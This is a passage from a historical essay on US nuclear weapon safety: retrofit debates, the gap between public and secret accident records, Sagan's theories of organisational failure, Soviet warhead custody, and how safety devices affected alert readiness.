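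Whether the retrofits were worth $360 million depends on the accidents they would have prevented. A retrofit that costs *C* pays for itself if it reduces the probability of an accident that would cost *L* by more than *C* / *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad accident would have cost $10 billion. The retrofit would then need to lower the chance of one over the bombs' remaining service by

$360 million / $10 billion = 3.6 percentage points.

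If the accident would have cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.36 points would have been enough. An accident that scattered plutonium might have cost about the lower figure, but a nuclear explosion in the United States could have cost far more than the higher one. Nobody could supply the probability, so neither side could win the argument with a calculation.

The value of a retrofit also depends on how long the weapon stays in service, so officials kept saying that replacements were due. If the factories needed four years to modify a bomb and its replacement would arrive in five, the bombs would gain about three years of safety on average, and the last ones only one. This was a good argument when the replacement date was firm, but the date seldom was. The government cancelled the B77 in December 1977 because of its cost. A timeline that Stevens reproduces lists at least four cancelled projects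 to replace the SRAM or its warhead. If the government had begun the Mark 28 retrofit in 1975 and finished in four years, the safer bombs would have been in service for about twelve years.

By the late 1980s, the Air Force could say that it had improved its fire procedures since Grand Forks and that only a few unmodified weapon types remained. Moe considered these its best arguments. Better procedures were cheap, quick to introduce and useful whatever the weapon's design. They made a fire less likely to reach a bomb, but they did not change what would happen inside the bomb if one did. The services had also had no serious nuclear weapon accident after Damascus, but this was weak evidence that the weapons were safe, since the outcome at Grand Forks had depended on the wind.

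The dispute over jurisdiction was more about who had the right to judge the weapons' safety than about whether they were safe. Around 1970, during a general review of old directives, the White House cancelled the 1961 order that gave the Commission a role in safety decisions. The Defense Department and the Commission's successors took about 13 years to agree on a replacement. Stevens blames much of the delay on Joe Luger, the Army's officer for nuclear safety, who openly denied that the civilian agencies had any legitimate role once the military had custody of a weapon. Stevens was directly involved in the dispute, but his account is consistent with Cotter's reported reply to the Fowler letter.

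### What Sandia could and could not do

A new bomb or warhead could not enter the stockpile until Sandia signed a release for it, and according to Schlosser, Peurifoy refused to sign for any design without the modern safety devices. The Air Force rarely objected. Peurifoy wrote that it supported new devices as long as they did not require changes to existing aircraft, additional work for crews or Air Force money. Engineers could usually meet these readiness and cost conditions in a new design, but meeting them in a weapon already on alert was much harder.

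Sandia had to defend its safety work even on new weapons. The Livermore laboratory blamed the B77's high cost on its electrical safety design, although later reviews pointed to the many new technologies throughout the bomb. In 1980 Livermore chose its own safety device to replace one of the two strong links in a cruise missile warhead, and it later tried to replace the other. Stevens concluded that no agreement between the agencies had ever assigned safety design to Sandia.

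Sandia had long since signed the release for weapons already in service. It could send letters, give briefings and advise on studies, but the services decided which weapons stayed on alert, and the money had to come through the budget. The campaigners also had no powerful sponsor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had taken up the laboratories' idea for coded locks, and a presidential order followed within about two years. Congress abolished that committee in 1977, the year Brodie began his plan.

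Sandia's advocates also depended on managers who had reasons to avoid conflict. In 1980 a government study under a retired general, Dodd Starbird, recommended that both departments form a high-level committee to oversee safety. They did not, and the Nuclear Weapons Council set up a safety committee only after nearly a decade. Drell told Congress in 1990 that people in the laboratories had been raising the alarm, but that there was "no effective way to pull that concern up to the top". Peurifoy recorded that he received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn.

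In October 1990 Sandia published a formal policy, signed by Al Narath, that gave nuclear safety priority in its weapon work. The policy grew out of a review that Peurifoy had commissioned three years earlier.

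## How nuclear weapon accidents were reported and learned from

Sandia's engineers and the officials who resisted refitting older weapons both cited the accident record to support their positions. But the military also kept a secret list of accidents, which Sandia's leading safety engineers did not see until decades later.

### A short public list and a long secret one

The US code name for a serious nuclear weapon accident is Broken Arrow. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser said the Defense Department uses the term for an unauthorised launch or jettisoning of a weapon, a fire, an explosion, a release of radioactivity or a nuclear detonation.

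The Department of Defense's public count of nuclear weapon accidents grew from 17 in the first list of 1968 to 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980, according to Maggelet and Oskins's *How Many Broken Arrows* (2014). The introduction to the department's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* gives a slightly different history, in which the Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977 and officials wrote another after the Titan II explosion at Damascus in September 1980. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), that explosion prompted the department to compile the list of 32. By one count, 31 of these accidents happened from 1950 to 1968 and the other was Damascus, so the first public list left out about 14 accidents that had already happened.

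In October 1967 the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the joint military organisation for nuclear weapons, issued a secret document, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), for commanders and others responsible for the weapons. It covers July 1957 to March 1967 and runs to 225 pages. The agency gathered reports from the services, contractors and civilian organisations, and planned to add new ones every quarter. Schlosser, who obtained the document under the Freedom of Information Act, estimated that it has about 1,000 entries, or roughly two a week.

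| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Up to 1968 | Accidents in the first public list |
| 32 | 1950–1980 | Accidents in the public list of 1981 |
| 43 | 1957–1967 | Numbered accidents at the start of the secret list |
| About 1,000 | 1957–1967 | Accidents and lesser incidents in the secret list |
| At least 1,200 | 1950–1968 | Weapons involved in incidents, not the incidents themselves |

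The last figure comes from a 1970s study cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*.

### Why the lists differ

Most of the gap comes from definitions. The military's joint agency defined an accident as the loss of a weapon or component, serious damage to one, a detonation of any kind, contamination or a danger to the public. An incident was a less serious event that made an accident more likely. The agency also counted as incidents any mistakes in assembly, testing, loading or transport that could start the arming sequence or turn a weapon into a dud. Many incidents were therefore reliability failures.

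Some entries describe trivial accidents, such as a forklift driver pushing 16 boxes of explosive castings off a trailer and slightly damaging them. Other accidents could have been much worse. A trolley carrying a live Mark 6 bomb broke away from the truck towing it and rolled into a ditch on the uphill side of the road. The other side had a steep embankment. The agency knew of five similar breakaways and blamed a weak coupling. In another accident, a crewman who had been on a 22-hour mission reached for the lever that opened the bomb doors and hit the bomb release instead.

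At least ten of the 43 numbered accidents involved only inert or training weapons, which could not have exploded. These accidents still mattered for safety. In the first of them, a crew lowered a training bomb from its aircraft without disconnecting the arming wires. The wires pulled out, the normal firing sequence began and the detonators fired. The agency had heard of very similar accidents on three occasions. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos told Schlosser that he had watched handlers at a NATO base in 1960 pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 bomb in the same way. A public list of damaged nuclear weapons would omit the training accident, but a designer could learn more from it than from many crashes, because the crew had set off a working firing circuit.

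Secrecy explains other omissions. In January 1961 an F-100 fighter on alert at Lakenheath in England dropped its external fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire and engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's high explosive detonated. The American and British governments both denied the accident. Accident 35 on the Defense Atomic Support Agency's secret list closely matches it. In that entry, burning fuel from a parked fighter's tanks burned through the bomb's side panels and exposed its detonators, though not its explosive. The military left Lakenheath off its public list.

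The public list also omits four accidents during Thor missile launches from Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the department had told reporters about at least two of them. Maggelet and Oskins could not find out why. It leaves out the 1980 fire at Grand Forks as well, presumably because the wind kept the flames away from the twelve weapons aboard. But Schlosser judged that 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bombs had no fissile core or were not fully assembled. The public total is therefore a poor measure of how often the country came close to a nuclear explosion.

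The short list also shaped what the military taught its own people. Reese compiled an account of nuclear weapon accidents from the department's public releases and press reports for a course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons. The Defense Nuclear Agency, successor to the agency that had issued the secret list, published the account.

### What reached the engineers

Sandia had asked for better accident information from the start. For his 1959 safety study, Carl Carlson had to collect accident data from services that the National Security Archive calls "recalcitrant". He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Archive could not establish whether the department ever did. In 1961 the laboratories were still asking for someone to compile detailed accident data in one place.

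The agency's list did not reach the people who most needed it. Peurifoy and Stevens first saw it when Schlosser showed it to them. They had never heard of many of the events and were very upset. Schlosser told Democracy Now! that the Air Force had not been telling the designers about problems in the field. Peurifoy later said he had been unaware of a large number of accidents because he had no access to the information. The accident reports that frightened him in 1973 were therefore only some of those that existed.

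By Schlosser's account, Peurifoy learned in the mid-1970s that the services had stopped telling him about accidents. The Fowler letter dates from the same period, but no known document connects the two. The services may well have considered accidents to deployed weapons their own business. Security clearance is an unlikely explanation, since Sandia's engineers designed the circuits that the list described.

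Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether crews had installed a safety modification, such as the one missing from the bombs in the Goldsboro crash. A weapon system's regular safety review would have revealed a missing modification, but usually years later. He also could not publish his comments on the accident. He wanted his history of Sandia's safety work to have the lowest possible classification, but the Department of Energy raised it, and censors removed much of the Goldsboro section before the National Security Archive obtained a copy.

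Sandia did sometimes learn of incidents. In 1962 ground crews at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an alert aircraft and found their ready/safe switches at "armed". The Defense Department did not class this as an accident, because nothing was damaged, and sent no response team. Stevens was also responsible for the cockpit control equipment, and he used that role to get one of his engineers, Paul Souder, involved. After seven months of work, Souder found that a loose nut in an aircraft junction box had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the cockpit switch. All four bombs had lost the same protection at once, although nobody had selected "armed". After this, the Air Force invited Sandia to its investigations almost automatically.

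The Navy also reported that a conventional missile's rocket motors had fired while the missile was attached to an aircraft on a carrier's deck. Sandia was already studying whether radio and radar signals could set off small electrically fired devices. It searched the nuclear stockpile and found that one bomb, the B27, relied on such a device as a main safety barrier. The bombs went into inert storage until engineers had replaced the part with a relay switch. The services accepted this loss of ready weapons, as they had with the unmodified Mark 39s after Goldsboro.

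The laboratories were also slow to learn. Sandia's military liaison staff wrote the manuals for disposal teams, which called for taking a damaged weapon completely apart where it lay. Stevens thought this dangerous and argued against it for much of his career, but his view did not fully prevail until after he retired in 1985. In 1960 Los Alamos considered whether an accidental detonation of one weapon could set off others stored or carried beside it. It was studying the question again in 1975, when it told the Commission that "there may be a problem".

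### Sagan's argument

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of American nuclear forces to test two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, a well-run organisation can keep serious accidents extremely rare through backup systems, strict discipline and learning from its mistakes. According to normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, complicated and closely connected systems will sometimes fail whatever their managers do. Sagan found many dangerous incidents, some of them previously unknown, although he had expected nuclear forces to be a hard case for normal accident theory because few organisations had more reason to be careful.

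The abstract of the conference paper *Limits of safety* describes three obstacles to safety in complex organisations. Adding backup devices often creates hidden ways for several of them to fail together. When the parts depend closely on each other, one failure quickly causes more. The people involved also have interests of their own, which limit what they learn from accidents.

The 1968 crash at Thule, which Sagan studied, shows how a backup can create a danger. The bomber was there to tell commanders whether an attack or a fault had silenced the radar station, so that they would be less likely to mistake a fault for the start of a war. But if it had crashed into the station, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they might in an attack. A nuclear explosion in the crash would have made that mistake even more likely. Fred Iklé, later Under Secretary of Defense for Policy,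 thought such an explosion would have brought the country very close to accidental nuclear war.

The delay in ending airborne alert also fits Sagan's claim about interests. SAC valued the flights, which continued for seven years after Goldsboro despite several more crashes.

Secrecy and fear of blame can stop people from reporting mistakes. A crew that reports its own error risks punishment, and its commander risks an inspection. Schlosser told Drollette that routine mistakes were rarely written down. For example, a weapon designer told Schlosser about technicians at a Florida air base who had accidentally charged a bomb's firing set and feared it was about to explode. A record built from such reports will miss an unknown number of close calls, so it can't show that they were rare. Sagan described political manoeuvring and even cover-ups that limited what anyone learned.

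Blair, the former missile officer, called Sagan's book the most careful study of nuclear weapon safety yet written. The strongest evidence against Sagan's argument is that the forces handled tens of thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Cases such as Souder's investigation also show that they could learn. Sagan accepted part of this. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes him as writing that the military had succeeded less than the public knew but more than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed the limits of organisations in general, not incompetence.

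### Why serious accidents became rare

The fall in listed accidents after 1968 is the best evidence for the optimists. The official list has 31 accidents from 1950 to 1968, about 1.6 a year. At that rate, it would include about 20 for the next 12 years, but it has one. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference.

Four of the 31 were crashes of B-52s on airborne alert: Goldsboro, Yuba City, Palomares and Thule. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much ending the flights contributed. Four crashes in the eight years from 1961 to 1968 is one every two years, so another 12 years of flights might have brought six more. The other 27 accidents occurred over 19 years, a rate that would have produced about 17 more by 1980. On these figures, ending the alert accounts for about a quarter of the fall:

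6 / (6 + 17 − 1) ≈ 0.27.

The true share was probably larger, because the other kinds of accident were already becoming less common. According to Stevens, the rate of accidents with sealed-pit weapons fell after the two serious crashes of 1961, while airborne alert continued. He doesn't say why. Better procedures may explain it, but the forces also changed how they moved their weapons.

Many of the earlier accidents happened outside airborne alert. Crews jettisoned bombs on routine missions, dropped them while loading cargo aircraft, and lost a transport carrying three weapons in a crash on take-off. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* attributes most of the known losses to aircraft that crashed or missiles that blew up, and notes that Air Force bombers no longer fly with live weapons. Keeping the weapons on the ground removed the most common cause of serious accidents, whether or not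 handling had improved.

The new safety devices can explain very little of the fall in Broken Arrows, because a strong link does not prevent a crash, and the crash still counts as a Broken Arrow. The count therefore mainly reflects how often the forces exposed weapons to crashes and fires. The forces cut that exposure partly because of what they learned from the accidents at Palomares and Thule.

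### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Everyone involved believed the missiles were unarmed, and they sat without a nuclear guard for hours before anyone noticed. Schlosser pointed out to Drollette that this was technically not an accident, because the weapons were not damaged, lost or stolen. The public heard about the flight because officers told the newspaper *Military Times*.

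Several separate checks should have caught the mistake, but all failed. An Air Force investigation that autumn found that crews had stopped following the formal procedures for tracking and checking the missiles. A Defense Science Board panel under a retired general, Larry Welch, and a task force under James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, described a long decline in the Air Force's attention to its nuclear work. In June 2008 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, forced out the service's civilian head and its chief of staff after an inquiry into another error, the mistaken shipment of nuclear missile parts to Taiwan.

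This time the cause was crews' carelessness about weapons that no longer seemed urgent, not pressure for readiness. Crews in the 1960s, by contrast, had taken risks to be ready within minutes. The failure of several checks at once fits Sagan's warning about backups, since each person could assume that someone else had looked. In *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book, Sagan wrote that American nuclear policy still too often seemed to assume that accidents would not happen.

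Outsiders still have trouble learning about possible accidents. Common Dreams reported that the Federation of American Scientists had found a photograph in a student briefing given at Los Alamos in April 2022. It shows four people inspecting what looks like a damaged B61 bomb, apparently in an aircraft shelter at Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. The photograph may show an accident or only a training exercise, and the briefing does not give the photograph's date or location.

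## Soviet custody of nuclear warheads

Through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, the Soviet Union kept its bombers and land-based missiles without warheads in peacetime. A separate organisation held the warheads in its own depots and would bring them out only on orders from the top leadership. Most of the serious American accidents, including those at Goldsboro and Palomares, involved weapons aboard aircraft. The Soviet arrangement made such accidents very unlikely, but Soviet forces probably needed hours to get ready.

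### Who held the warheads

Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, traces the practice to the first Soviet bombs in the working paper *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The bombs were stored as components that only specialised crews could assemble. For about a decade, the weapons industry did the assembly and would have delivered the bombs to the troops. Podvig thinks releasing them would have required a joint decision by political and military leaders.

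In 1958 the Soviet government gave custody of its nuclear warheads to a new body, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, often called the 12th GUMO after its Russian initials. By then, American custodians usually belonged to the service that would use the weapons, but the 12th Main Directorate had no bombers or missiles of its own. A Soviet air commander who wanted a bomb had to get it from officers who did not answer to him.

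A source told the CIA (1963) that the KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the depots, controlled their security and escorted warheads by rail to the units that received them. *The War was Averted*, the memoir of Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran the Soviet nuclear arsenal in Cuba in 1962, partly supports this. Beloborodov recalled that his trains unloaded on KGB-controlled ground at a northern naval base, but that officers of the 12th Main Directorate prepared and moved the warheads. The KGB therefore seems to have provided security while the directorate looked after the weapons.

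### From the depot to the launcher

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a Soviet unit would have received its warheads roughly as follows.

1. The high command sent an order containing an authorisation code, and the unit compared it with a code that the General Staff had distributed in advance.
2. Troops of the 12th Main Directorate took the warheads out of storage and loaded them onto special vehicles.
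3. They drove to a designated point, such as part of an airfield.
4. They attached each warhead to its missile or loaded each bomb onto its aircraft.

The code in the first step only showed that the order was genuine. It did not unlock anything, because Soviet warheads had no equivalent of the permissive action link until much later.

How long it took to get a warhead from its depot onto a weapon depended largely on the distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the troops needed half an hour to confirm the order and open the store, an hour to load the vehicles and an hour to attach the first warhead. If the depot was 80 kilometres away and the convoy averaged 30 kilometres an hour, the first weapon would be ready in just over five hours. With a depot on the same airfield it would take two and a half hours, whereas SAC's alert bombers had 15 minutes to take off.

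In The Moscow Times' *Nuclear bombers carried dummies*, a Soviet aviation official said that some bombers stood ready, but that crews would have had to attach the missiles before take-off. Airmen handled real nuclear weapons only in ground exercises, where they trained to install them quickly.

Custody was different on ships and submarines from the start. Nuclear torpedoes and missiles began to enter naval service in the late 1950s, and the crew took custody when the weapons came aboard because a vessel at sea had no depot to return them to.

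### The warheads sent to Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear weapons to Cuba, which started the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads on the island: 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for light bombers. Ships also brought 60 warheads for longer-range missiles, though 24 of them never came ashore. Submarines carried four more warheads for their torpedoes.

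Accounts differ on what stopped local commanders from using the nuclear weapons in Cuba without authorisation. According to the Archive, they could not use the longer-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they could have fired the tactical weapons. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, wrote that none of the weapons had a technical safeguard, and that only procedures and separate storage prevented unauthorised use. Both could be right if the codes were like those Podvig describes, which authorised officers to act but did not lock the weapon. Beloborodov said that missile officers needed an order through their own chain of command and that the warhead custodians needed special codes. Unauthorised use would therefore have required both groups to cooperate.

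The commanders' authority to use the weapons is also uncertain. On 8 September the staff of Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, prepared an order allowing General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to use tactical weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, later said that commanders had received the same authority orally. Kramer concluded that Pliyev had no such authority during the crisis.

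On 26 October Pliyev apparently told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for approval and for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused. The next day, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) banned the use of nuclear weapons from missiles, Lunas or aircraft without instructions from Moscow. PAVLOV was Pliyev's code name.

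Some warheads may have been moved anyway. Beloborodov told Kramer in 1994 that none had left storage during the crisis, but he wrote in his memoir that after President Kennedy's speech of 22 October his troops took "partial measures" to bring warheads closer to the most remote units, so that they could be handed over faster. He may have meant a move from one store to another. Even that would mean that within days of the alarm, Soviet officers had begun to reduce the separation between warheads and units to be ready sooner.

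Khrushchev had also considered giving Fidel Castro command of the tactical forces in Cuba, and in November his envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining weapons. Mikoyan changed his mind as Castro became less predictable. To explain the reversal, he suggested telling Castro that an "unpublished law" prohibited the Soviet Union from transferring nuclear weapons, and Moscow agreed. The United States had a published law prohibiting such transfers, though its custodians in Europe were struggling to comply with it.

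### Eastern Europe after the crisis

Kramer argues that the crisis made Soviet leaders less willing to share control with their European allies, though he calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents were still closed in Moscow. The East European armies had Soviet aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but Soviet troops kept all the warheads. A senior Czechoslovak officer said that nobody from his side could enter the storage sites. The Soviets had no counterpart to NATO's practice of hanging American bombs under allied aircraft.

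Excluding the allies also helped readiness. Kramer points out that East European officials might have hesitated if they had needed to approve a strike, particularly East Germans asked to approve attacks on West Germany. Tight control removed this possible delay, so Soviet commanders had less reason than their American counterparts to see control and readiness as opposed.

Concern for readiness brought the warheads nearer to the front. Two pre-crisis agreements allowed the Soviet Union to rush warheads to Czechoslovakia in an emergency. A treaty of December 1965 instead placed them permanently at three sites in the west of the country. Its title refers to measures "to Increase the Combat Readiness of Missile Forces".

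### Missiles on alert

In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union began to deploy long-range missiles in silos, where they could stay ready to launch. These missiles could reach the United States, and their warheads were no longer stored separately. Warhead troops fitted the warhead to each missile and then handed custody of the armed missile to its crew.

Electronic controls replaced the earlier custody arrangement. According to Kramer, the Soviet Union began building devices that block unauthorised use into its strategic missiles in the later 1960s, and tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. If he is right, Soviet missile crews faced a central lock about a decade before SAC's Minuteman crews did. Podvig, citing an interview with a former Soviet official, writes that the Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision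 with a large asteroid.

In the system Podvig describes, the launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the warning system indicated an attack, Soviet leaders would confer and could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for launch orders. They would normally order a launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory had confirmed the attack, and even then they could choose not to.

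This arrangement addressed the danger that an attack would kill everyone who held the codes. Soviet leaders could give permission while they were still alive without committing themselves to a launch. But this left fewer barriers in a crisis, when mistakes were most dangerous.

The preliminary command also activated a reserve command post. If the leadership was destroyed, the post could send the launch order through Perimeter, which used rockets to transmit it directly to the silos. Blair (1993) described the system as automatic except for a small team that carried out certain mechanical procedures. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, writes that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s but never operated the system that way. His account is better supported, though he says it is unknown how much freedom the operators had.

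Central control was probably weaker at sea. A paper by Blair for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States cites a CIA report on Russia in the 1990s. The CIA warned that the unlock codes might be fairly widespread at alternative command centres and that some submarine crews might be able to launch on their own.

### Why the two systems differed

Blair attributes Soviet central control to a political culture that rejected giving generals launch authority in advance. The KGB guards and separate custodians fit this explanation. But Malinovsky's ministry drafted such authority for Pliyev, and Podvig writes that planners in the 1960s assumed the high command could delegate launch authority if necessary. Distrust of officers explains who held the warheads better than it explains why they stayed off the launchers.

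Technology accounts for more of the separation. An alert force needs timely warning and the ability to launch quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) states that until the early 1970s the Soviet Union had no warning system that would let it place missiles on alert. Its earliest long-range missiles also could not stay at high readiness, so fitting their warheads in advance would have gained little. Bombers mattered less to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Even in 1987, it had 165 bombers carrying 860 warheads, while the United States had 361 carrying 5,070.

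Soviet strategy also relied on a crisis that would give the forces time to get ready, whereas SAC prepared for an attack with almost no warning. In the later 1960s a high-level Soviet commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating, which required missiles in protected silos. The Soviet military could accept heavy losses because it planned to hit relatively few targets. It estimated in one document that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

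The timing of the change supports the technical explanation. Once missiles could stand ready in silos, the Soviet Union fitted their warheads despite any distrust it had of the crews. It then relied on electronic controls to restrain the crews.

### Speed, vulnerability and accidents

Central storage made the Soviet force slow to respond and easier to disarm. If one depot held the bombs for a whole regiment, dispersing the aircraft would not protect their weapons. A strike with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the depot would have the same chance of leaving the regiment without bombs, however many bombers escaped. Loading the convoys after an order also gave an attacker more time.

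Hiding the warheads reduced this vulnerability. American intelligence detected none of them in Cuba during the crisis and never located their storage bunkers. Beloborodov's convoys looked like ordinary military transport, with household goods piled visibly on some trucks.

In return, the Soviet Union avoided the kinds of accident that came from loading nuclear weapons on bombers in peacetime. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with these weapons aboard, so a leaking wing, a refuelling collision or an engine fire could destroy a bomber without involving a nuclear weapon.

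Moving the weapons was also dangerous, and the danger came at the worst time. In Cuba some warheads travelled more than 1,100 kilometres by road. Beloborodov's drivers moved them only by day because local motorists drove fast, cut into the convoys and left their headlights on full beam. The ship that took the warheads home was lightly loaded and rolled dangerously in a severe storm near Britain. The hot climate made storage difficult too, because temperatures above 20°C could affect the warheads' precise adjustment. Crews cooled the stores with household air conditioners and ice from food suppliers.

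The balance still favoured storage unless alarms were frequent. Suppose that a weapon on alert has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident each day, and that a road journey carries ten times that risk. A thousand weapons kept on alert for a year would have

1,000 × 365 × 0.000001 = 0.365

accidents on average. Taking the same thousand out of storage and back once would add 1,000 × 2 × 0.00001, or 0.02. On these invented figures, the Soviet forces would have had to mobilise about 18 times a year to face the same risk.

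The number of Soviet accidents is unknown. Podvig calls the record "fragmentary and incomplete" and says that documents about accidents are virtually nonexistent, so historians rely on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. He is nevertheless fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become known. That is plausible for a sunken submarine or a nuclear explosion, which would be hard to hide, but much less so for a dropped bomb or a safety switch found in the wrong position. Even the American public list left out most of the events on the military's secret list. The small number of known Soviet accidents is therefore weak evidence that Soviet handling was safe.

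### Russian storage today

Russia still keeps some of its warheads apart from their launchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that its military stockpile has about 4,400 warheads. About 892 are on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles, or 36 per cent of the total. The Bulletin also counts about 200 warheads at heavy bomber bases as deployed. The remaining 2,600 include about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which are for shorter-range weapons.

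Russia says that all its non-strategic warheads are "concentrated at centralized storage bases" in peacetime. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Non-strategic weapons storage and deployment procedures in Russia* (2022), two types of site fit this description: 12 large national depots and about 35 smaller ones at or near military bases. The store for the Kaliningrad region is more than 1,000 kilometres from its parent depot, and the one at the Soltsy air base is on the base. A warhead in "central" storage can therefore be a short drive from its aircraft. Zagorski, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports concern that weapons stored close to their delivery vehicles would be available for early deployment.

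The 12th Main Directorate still has custody. Its troops bring bombs and air-launched missiles to the airfield, complete any final assembly and keep control until they load the weapons onto an aircraft that is ready to take off, when the crew takes over. They usually meet ground-launched missile units away from base and attach the warheads there. According to the project, the troops can probably keep warheads in the field for days, perhaps weeks, before returning them to storage.

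Russia's ally Belarus may become part of this system. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a nuclear weapons storage site there appeared to be nearing completion. A finished site would not prove that it held warheads or show who would control them. Russian warheads stored there would be closer to NATO's borders than those in most Russian depots, much as the 1965 treaty put Soviet warheads near NATO in western Czechoslovakia.

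## What the safety devices cost in readiness

Separate custody delayed Soviet forces by hours, because convoys had to carry the warheads out to the bombers and missiles. The American services expected their own safety devices to delay them by minutes and to turn some weapons into duds. On the public record, that prediction came true on a large scale only once, when the mechanical safing device in the Navy's W47 warhead jammed. There are no published measurements of how most of the other devices affected readiness, so testing the prediction depends partly on indirect evidence such as alert rates.

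The table compares six devices and modifications. The fourth column counts from the year in which engineers had a workable design.

| Device | Feared cost | Who objected | Years to general fitting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensing devices | Interference with arming during re-entry | The Army's Picatinny Arsenal; some Sandia project groups | About 3 (1958–1961) | No public data on duds |
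| ALT 197 | None on record | Nobody on record | No public start date; urgent after January 1961 | Mark 39 Mod 2 bombs without it out of use until modified |
| PALs in Europe | Codes lost in an attack; equipment failure | The Joint Chiefs, mainly for weapons in American hands | 2 to 3 to the first missiles; no public data on completion | Battery and charger faults; no public data on delay |
| PALs on bombers | An order arriving without a code; a jammed lock | SAC | Perhaps 20, but the date is disputed | No public data |
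| W47 mechanical device | None before deployment | Nobody on record | 0 (part of the original design) | Mechanism jammed; every W47 eventually withdrawn |
| ENDS | Money and factory time taken from new weapons | Sandia managers, then Pentagon officials | 8 to the first bomb; 21 until the SRAM left alert in 1990 | No public data on duds |

The services' objections were a poor guide to which device would fail. The device that hurt readiness most met no recorded opposition, and SAC spent years resisting locks that have no publicly known failures. The objections could still be useful, as when the Army's complaint about the motion-sensing switches led Sandia to make them close during launch instead of re-entry.

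How long a device was delayed depended heavily on who wanted it. The sensing switches reached the stockpile in about three years because of the rush after Sputnik, and a presidential order led to locks on weapons in Europe despite the Joint Chiefs' doubts. Adding ENDS to older weapons had no comparable sponsor.

### Alert rates before and after

Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) history of its alert force lists how many bombers and missiles were on alert on the last day of each year. From 1965 it also lists how many bombers SAC was required to have on alert. These counts are more useful than the percentages SAC announced. For example, 519 of the command's 1,526 bombers, or 34 per cent, were on alert at the end of 1961, although SAC had reported in July that half were. The announced share probably left out aircraft in units that were not yet ready.

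| 31 December | Bombers required on alert | Bombers on alert | Minuteman missiles on alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 340 | 314 | 782 |
| 1969 | 190 | 100 | 975 |
| 1972 | 174 | 49 | 900 |
| 1976 | 103 | 103 | 917 |
| 1977 | 103 | 97 | 921 |
| 1980 | 101 | 101 | 976 |
| 1985 | 74 | 74 | 946 |
| 1990 | 53 | 53 | 901 |

The bombers fell short of the requirement at the end of every year from 1965 to 1974. From 1975 to 1990 they fell short only twice, by six aircraft in 1977 and by one in 1989.

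SAC's historians attribute the severe shortage of aircraft on alert in the late 1960s to the war in Southeast Asia. On 12 November 1969, SAC counted 75 bombers, or 38 per cent of its regular bomber alert force, as "degraded", and 53 tankers were missing from alert. Crews were rotating between combat tours and alert duty, and some units had fewer than one crew per aircraft. The war took far more bombers off alert than any safety device is known to have done.

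The retrofit of the Mark 28 bomb is a more direct test of the effect on readiness. Technicians worked on these bombs from 1984 to 1985 and again from 1988. Strategic Air Command met its requirement at the end of each of those years except 1989, when it was one bomber short.

A retrofit would probably be hard to see in the figures. As a rough calculation, suppose that 190 alert bombers carried four bombs each, and that technicians needed each bomb for two weeks during a four-year programme. Work on the 760 bombs would take 1,520 bomb-weeks, spread over 208 weeks, so about seven bombs, or about 1 per cent of the total, would be away at any time. Spare bombs could cover them.

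SAC began to require an outside unlock code for Minuteman missiles in 1977, under the Rivet Save programme. The number of missiles on alert in the 1,000 Minuteman silos fell from 917 at the end of 1976 to 910 two years later, then rose to 976 by the end of 1980. Although the codes did not cause this improvement, they evidently did not prevent it.

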